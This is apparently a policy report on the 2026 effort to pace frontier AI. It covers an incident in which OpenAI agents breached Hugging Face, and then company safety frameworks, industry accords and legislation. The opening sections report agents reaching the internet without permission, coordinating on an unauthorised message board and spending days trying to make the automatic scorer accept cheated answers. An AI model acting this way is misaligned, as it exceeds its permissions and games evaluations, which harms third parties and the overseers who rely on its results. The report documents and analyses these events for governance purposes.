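OpenAI had an earlier warning in late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed. The break-in followed within days. Gradual progress is supposed to reveal problems like this while they can still be corrected, and OpenAI had about six weeks to correct this one.

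Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a METR text reposted by beSpacific, reports that two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Greenblatt (2026), under the same title, recounts that the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept their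 answers. The danger therefore came from agents pursuing a high score by means nobody had approved, without any person directing the attack.

For now, an investigation like this depends on the company's consent. OpenAI decided which week the investigation would cover, although the agents had been misbehaving since May. It could also remove information, though the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible. In late July, about a month before these findings appeared, METR had asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

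### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement and a month before METR's findings, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They say society might need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier. They ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

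They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on the day it appeared. It had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The statement's website showed 1,171 signatories the next day, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) includes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's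 and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

The signatories were a small but influential minority of staff, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, was conspicuously missing.

The break-in probably made an existing worry more urgent and easier to express in public, but its role is easy to overstate. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that it had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. But the statement does not mention it, and only one of the first 70 public comments by signatories does. Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way to pause.

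### What the signatories disagreed about

The signatories' comments show that they had agreed on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

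They also differed over who should act. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped the companies would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. His colleague Luke Drago warned that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

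They also disagreed about China. Dylan Moore of OpenAI said America should keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen of Google pointed out that China had shown interest in working together on safety, and he wanted to take up the offer.

People with such different views could sign the 2026 statement because it left the hard choices open. It did not specify what would trigger a slowdown, how large the slowdown should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that cheated. The statement has more support from the people who would have to carry it out than the open letter of March 2023, which was much more definite but did not have the backing of the leading companies.

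Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the resulting text was much too soft. He compared it to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes while disagreeing about whether it will collapse. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording understated the danger but defended the compromise because a blunter text would have attracted fewer prominent signatories. The compromise seems right for a first step, but the coalition could split over any of the details needed to turn the request into a limit.

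### From concern to limits

OpenAI made the most concrete change. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. The reasons included the break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety framework. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers.

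These limits slowed OpenAI for a time, and they show that a company can correct some mistakes while takeoff is under way. But OpenAI chose the limits and could lift them, and they did not apply to its rivals. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had by then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. OpenAI had slowed while a close competitor carried on, which is the difficulty the employees had described three weeks earlier.

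The incident seemed to matter less in Washington than inside the companies. Altman visited Congress the week of the statement, and when reporters asked whether Hugging Face had come up, he said "not really", according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. The White House was drafting a framework for testing new models. The framework was voluntary in name, but thezvi considered it mandatory in practice.

The government had already shown that it could impose binding restrictions. Earlier that summer, export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But these restrictions came before the news of the break-in and followed few published rules. They governed who could use finished models but did not limit how fast companies could train new ones.

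In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the auditing of AI companies, one of which sets up a register of auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. This binds auditors and could make later rules more credible, but it doesn't change the pace of AI development, and some forecasters expect AI to have automated coding before 2029. Later that month, amid alarm over AI agents acting on their own, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

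Calls for pacing from three company heads and a voluntary White House accord followed in September, but neither created a binding limit. The companies would probably need the government's help to agree on one, because American competition law may treat an agreement between rivals to slow development as an illegal restriction of output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. In December Amodei was still setting out principles for future legislation.

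The break-in helped spread concern within days, but more than four months later there was still no binding limit on the pace of frontier AI. That is not unusually slow for legislation, and the damage was small enough that lawmakers could reasonably treat it as one problem among many. A more harmful incident might lead them to act faster. But if AI goes from automating coding to matching the best human experts in 9 to 18 months, as the AI Futures Project's median forecasts suggest, governments that start negotiating only after the next warning may not finish in time.

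## Promises among AI companies and how they weaken

With no binding limit on pace, AI companies have made many promises of their own. Some changed what the companies did. Several companies now publish risk reports or let outside evaluators in, and one has delayed a training run by at least six weeks. But none of the promises in force requires a company to stay slow while a rival speeds up. Several promises have also weakened without anyone openly breaking them, because the company that makes a promise usually defines its terms, judges whether it has kept them, and can publish a new version.

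The table applies the four questions about an agreement to the main arrangements. The safety frameworks in the second row are the companies' own policies on which AI capabilities trigger which safeguards.

| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Models whose risks exceed a level the company sets | Mostly the company | No penalty |
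| Safety frameworks, since 2023 | One company each | Training or release beyond certain capabilities | The company, with some outside review | No penalty in the framework itself |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, then OpenAI, on access for evaluators | Nothing yet; proposes limits on speed | Embedded evaluators | No penalty |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies | Neither capability nor speed; requires controls and audits | Company staff, an outside auditor, a board committee | No penalty |
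| Anthropic's measures, 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | One training run, some releases, early research use of new models | Mostly Anthropic | No penalty |
| OpenAI's proposal, 30 November 2026 | Nobody yet | How far AI may exceed human ability | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

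On paper, that is stronger than anything the companies jointly promised in 2026. But each company decided for itself what level of risk was intolerable, and missing the deadline had few consequences beyond bad publicity. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Elon Musk's xAI issued a draft that February and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but didn't do so until August.

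The commitments still had some effect. Publishing a framework became normal for leading developers, and lawmakers later borrowed the idea. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Small changes to Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the easiest framework to follow over time because the company keeps old versions online. The original sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models outgrew its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

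The first changes were small. Anthropic (2026) records in its public log that in 2024 it finished a round of safety tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. It said the extra days had made the tests better. The delay probably harmed nobody, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. But it responded to the missed deadline by doubling the limit to six months in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, and it concluded from the year's experience that its policies needed more flexibility.

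A more important change came on 14 May 2025. The third safety level, ASL-3, required Anthropic to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. The security standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 also excluded other sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the revision as minor in its log, but it made the standard easier to meet eight days before Anthropic first applied it, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

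Not every revision went in this direction. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

### Rewritten thresholds

A company can also weaken a promise by changing the point at which it applies. In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like.

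Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 2026, no longer has a threshold for entry-level research. Models now cross the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. A separate threshold still addresses part of the old concern by covering AI that could sabotage its developer's work.

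Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of normal progress in one. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year, and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain each year. Two years at that rate produce an 81-fold gain, so a doubling would mean making that gain in one year.

Careful people could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is 1.9 times the earlier rate, just short of a doubling, but the range of uncertainty includes a doubling. METR's index may also not be the right measure of overall progress, and someone still has to judge how much of the change came from AI.

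Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a second rewritten threshold, for new biological and chemical weapons. In March 2025, the test was whether AI could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. By July 2026, it was whether AI could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. It's hard to tell from the text alone whether the rule became looser, because replacing an expert sounds harder than helping a programme, but the new wording also covers teams much smaller than a state. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the real threat better.

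### Dropping the promise to pause

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to stop. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also blamed Washington. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* quotes a passage in which Anthropic said policy there had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

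The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every developer should do. For AI that automates research, it recommends that every developer have security strong enough to resist the best-resourced attackers and controls that would stop even a malicious chief executive from using the system to cause a catastrophe. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all its important development work and test its models systematically. These steps could help a great deal, but Anthropic does not promise that they will provide the protection it recommends. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments".

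Over several years, the exception for reckless rivals grew from a narrow one into the normal rule. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. By late 2024, it said it might do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3, Anthropic promises to follow some of its industry-wide recommendations only if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

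The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made later agreements between companies and governments harder. He credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to act on it. In a second post, he calls the new document a plan of action that Anthropic can change at any time. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes and joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, thinks that such specific promises were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better.

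Readers also disagreed about what the company had promised. In the LessWrong thread *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its AI if it needed time to get safeguards ready. The description does not explicitly mention pausing while other companies keep going, but the reader thought it would be strange to assume an unstated exception for that case.

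Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is serious. But companies were already racing in 2023, when it made the promise, so competitive pressure was foreseeable. Anyone relying on its next promise has reason to wonder whether equally foreseeable pressure will end that one too.

Goals without penalties can still influence a company's work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. This is modest evidence because Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result itself. Meeting the goal also did not require the company to let a competitor get ahead.

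### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI made similar changes. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and keep developing one only if its risk was high or lower.

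The second version, in April 2025, dropped the two lower ratings and stopped tracking persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its other policies. A model with high capabilities could now go on sale if its safeguards "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm. That may be sensible for a capable model with good protection, but it leaves much of the decision to whoever interprets "sufficiently".

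The new version also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

These conditions make the clause stricter than Anthropic's 2024 version, but the minimum still depends on the least careful company. Suppose three developers have safeguards of strength 8, 7 and 2 on an invented scale. If the company at 2 releases a dangerous model, the company at 8 can drop to 3 and still be more protective than the company at 2. The company at 7 can do the same if it has a similar clause. One careless release could thus weaken safeguards at two companies that would each have preferred to keep them.

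Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules again after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The new rules could be stricter, because the break-in exposed dangers during testing and training that rules about finished models did not cover well.

### Why companies avoid fixed triggers

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) examined how the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would work in a crisis. The frameworks were fairly strong on prevention, with clear internal triggers and named decision-makers, but offered little on how companies and governments should respond together once prevention had failed. None had an explicit trigger for a cyberattack that disabled a biology laboratory's safety systems, or for a model that copied itself out of a company's control but could not improve itself further. In such a case, the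 companies would either be discussing a joint response for the first time or acting without knowing how the others made decisions.

The Hugging Face break-in was a small example, since OpenAI took four days after the disclosure to trace the intrusion to its own agents.

Mengesha attributes the gap partly to companies free riding on each other's preparations. Companies also have reasons to avoid precise rules, since a fixed trigger limits what managers can do when a competitor gets ahead, and ambiguity helps a company bargain with regulators. Precise rules can also be wrong. People stop taking a trigger seriously and press the company to relax it if it goes off too early, and a trigger that is set too late goes off only after the harm has begun.

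Uncertainty about where the danger begins also weakens cooperation. In climate experiments that Mengesha cites, players must pay into a shared fund to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when they don't know how much is enough, even if they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI companies face the same uncertainty, because nobody knows exactly which capability would be catastrophic.

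Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies, governments and operators of critical infrastructure would file plans for specified emergencies in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it would commit. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act. The registry would make it harder to reinterpret a vague promise later. The analysis is conceptual, and nobody has tested such a registry for AI. Mengesha also credits AI companies' frameworks with firm commitments to halt when safeguards are missing, but Anthropic no longer had such a commitment by the end of February 2026.

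Companies are starting to face outside penalties for breaking their commitments. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, lets the state fine a large developer that does not follow the framework the law requires it to publish. Anthropic meets this requirement with a separate compliance document, which thezvi takes as a sign that companies can write one framework for the law and another that reflects how they actually intend to act. Because that document is separate, the more ambitious goals in Anthropic's voluntary policy remain optional.

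### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an industry-wide limit on the speed of AI development, which safety frameworks had mostly avoided. He had borrowed the phrase from the employees' July statement. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face agents had shown what a misaligned group of AI systems might do. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over computers across the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

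Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

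*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's rivals responded within hours. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. He expected AI progress to remain rapid but slower than it could be.

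They did not all mean the same thing by pacing. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Holding back a product can prevent outsiders from misusing it, but the developer can still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one, so this kind of pacing would not address Amodei's first worry.

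Critics doubted the companies' motives as well as the plan. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said he would otherwise regard the effort as an attempt to get rules that favoured them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not want the industry to police itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone.

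The promise about evaluators soon ran into difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI let them in, but by early December thezvi judged that neither company was giving them the full access of an employee, partly because both had trade secrets to protect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, and that METR has received money from a funder whose co-founder, Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. A company that chooses and pays its evaluator has some influence over how thoroughly the evaluator looks, though these ties do not show that any evaluation was biased.

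### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

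The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they break into other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team test those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a committee of independent directors to ensure that any problems were fixed. The signatories agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the measures into law.

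These terms cover how a company manages its models. They do not limit how capable the models may become or how fast, though such limits were the point of Amodei's essay. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the Accord has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Gan's (2026) economic model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the Accord will not slow the race.

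The Accord did bring in Meta and xAI, whose leaders had seemed less interested in joint restraint than those of Anthropic and OpenAI. An audit could also catch a company ignoring its own safety rules. But a company could pass every audit while doubling the speed of its research.

### The proposals of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation should include risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would mean that the government could block a developer from training or releasing a model above certain capability levels unless its safety and security had improved to match. He still opposed a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the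 technology's benefits.

On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI suggested defining the limits by perplexity, its measure of progress in pretraining. Anthropic disputes that choice.

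Both proposals would bind competing companies to the same limit, which no existing framework does. Amodei wanted Congress to write the limit into law, while Altman and Brockman proposed an agreement among the companies. Until one of these happens, each company chooses its own obligations.

Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if the work was not finished, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research to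 make later models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project used its forecasters' model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

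By that estimate, only about 5% to 7% of Anthropic's six-week delay would become extra time for the world, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue in the meantime. Amodei and the forecasters could therefore both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead in a delay that hardly changes when the first dangerous system appears.

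Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is harsher. It argues that no outsider saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides which research counts as safety work during the 14-day wait and when that work is good enough for training to resume. Meanwhile, the company's products had arrived on time, including two new models shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November.

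Tech Trenches also found that in its October filing to sell shares, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The November announcement was therefore less of a new sacrifice, but the delay is more believable because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Anthropic's safety policy does not give the public the protection that securities law gives investors.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much, but index funds were also buying the shares that day, so the size of the rise is hard to interpret.

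### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law makes it easier for a company to slow down alone than to agree on a slowdown with its competitors. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between rivals to fix prices or restrict output, whatever the motive. They judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A promise by several AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

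A safety motive might not protect an agreement among AI companies from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court considered a professional rule that stopped engineers from competing on price, which the engineers defended by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was unsafe. AI companies could try to argue that their case is different, but losing could be expensive because private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can recover three times their losses.

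Existing antitrust exemptions help only in part, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research and standards development. Companies could use it to work together on tests for dangerous behaviour, for example, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to delay their next models. Holland & Knight also warns that a pacing agreement could expose trade secrets or raise questions about directors' duties to shareholders.

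*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. He was right about work a company can do alone, such as delaying its own models. The waiver matters once each company wants assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

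Gomez opposes a waiver because it could allow the kind of harm competition law exists to prevent. If the leading companies could privately agree on who may build what, they might choose limits that also kept smaller competitors from catching up. The American Conservative makes the same objection and warns that expensive safety rules would favour companies that can already afford them. A waiver could reduce this danger if it covered only specific limits, required the companies to publish their agreement and let a regulator reject it. Congress could also set the limit itself, and then the companies would not need to agree among themselves.

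## National laws and international bodies, and how they diverge

No government has set a limit on the speed of AI development. As of 5 December 2026, the laws in force mostly require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents or keep certain products off the market. Governments have also held four AI summits and linked their testing institutes, and Washington and Beijing have opened talks. However, the only rules with penalties are national, state or European.

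| Arrangement | Whom it binds | What it limits | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies that sell or use AI in the EU | Some uses and products; risks from the largest models | EU AI Office, national regulators | Fines |
| California's frontier AI law | Large developers | No cap; requires safety frameworks and incident reports | State agencies | Fines |
| Three federal bills | Nobody yet | Release of dangerous models; in one bill, growth in capabilities | Government or independent evaluators | The government could block a model |
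| China's generative AI rules | Services open to the Chinese public | Content and public release | State regulators | Penalties, including suspension |
| Summit declarations, since 2023 | Nobody in law | Nothing specific | Nobody | No penalty |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nobody in law | Nothing; members compare testing methods | Nobody | No penalty |
| US–China understandings, autumn 2026 | Two governments, informally | Major military action without a human involved | Unsettled | No penalty |

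### The European Union

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to any company that places AI on the European market, wherever it is based. It bans a few practices and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring. General-purpose models have separate rules, and since August 2025 developers of the most powerful ones have had to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Most major AI companies have agreed to a non-binding code of practice on how to comply, according to Chatham House, a London think tank.

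In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. That was six days before most of the Act's provisions were due to apply. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, stand-alone high-risk systems must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The duty to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable way moved to 2 December 2026.

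Although the amendments delayed parts of the law, they kept its basic approach of matching rules to risk, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they also added new prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger part in enforcement. The delay mainly affects how ordinary organisations use AI, so it matters more for slow adoption than for the race between laboratories.

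### American states

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *United States*, Tam's guide for AI developers, lists the state laws that come next. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Connecticut chose a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reporting.

California may soon go much further. In the autumn, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations, which Wiblin describes and supports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Under these, the state could order a company to shut down a model when danger was imminent, and state-licensed evaluators would have continuing access to every major developer. Companies would also report each quarter what share of their compute went to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if the risk became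 unacceptable.

The cap would be the first legal limit aimed directly at automated AI research, but it is the part most likely to be dropped. When the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap. Even if the cap is kept, lawmakers will have to define "AI research" so that a company can't avoid the cap by relabelling its work.

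Timing is another difficulty. The legislature returns on 7 December, and an ordinary bill passed next year would not take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin thinks AI could be doing nearly all the work of developing its successors by summer 2027. Most of the AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a later date. But even if AI does not automate coding until spring 2028, regulators would have only a few months to learn how to use a law that took effect that January.

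The Trump administration has opposed such state laws, but only Congress can clearly override them. Several draft bills in 2026 would have done so in exchange for new federal powers. The Great American AI Act, a June draft, would have blocked for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A September Senate draft would have let the federal government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

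Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state laws. This worry is reasonable because the field moves fast. If Congress sets a weak rule and forbids states to add to it, the country has to wait for Congress to act again when the rule proves inadequate.

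### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to do the testing.

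The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, could limit how fast companies increase AI capabilities, or limit the compute and other inputs used to develop them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

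Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the limits on growth could begin around September 2028.

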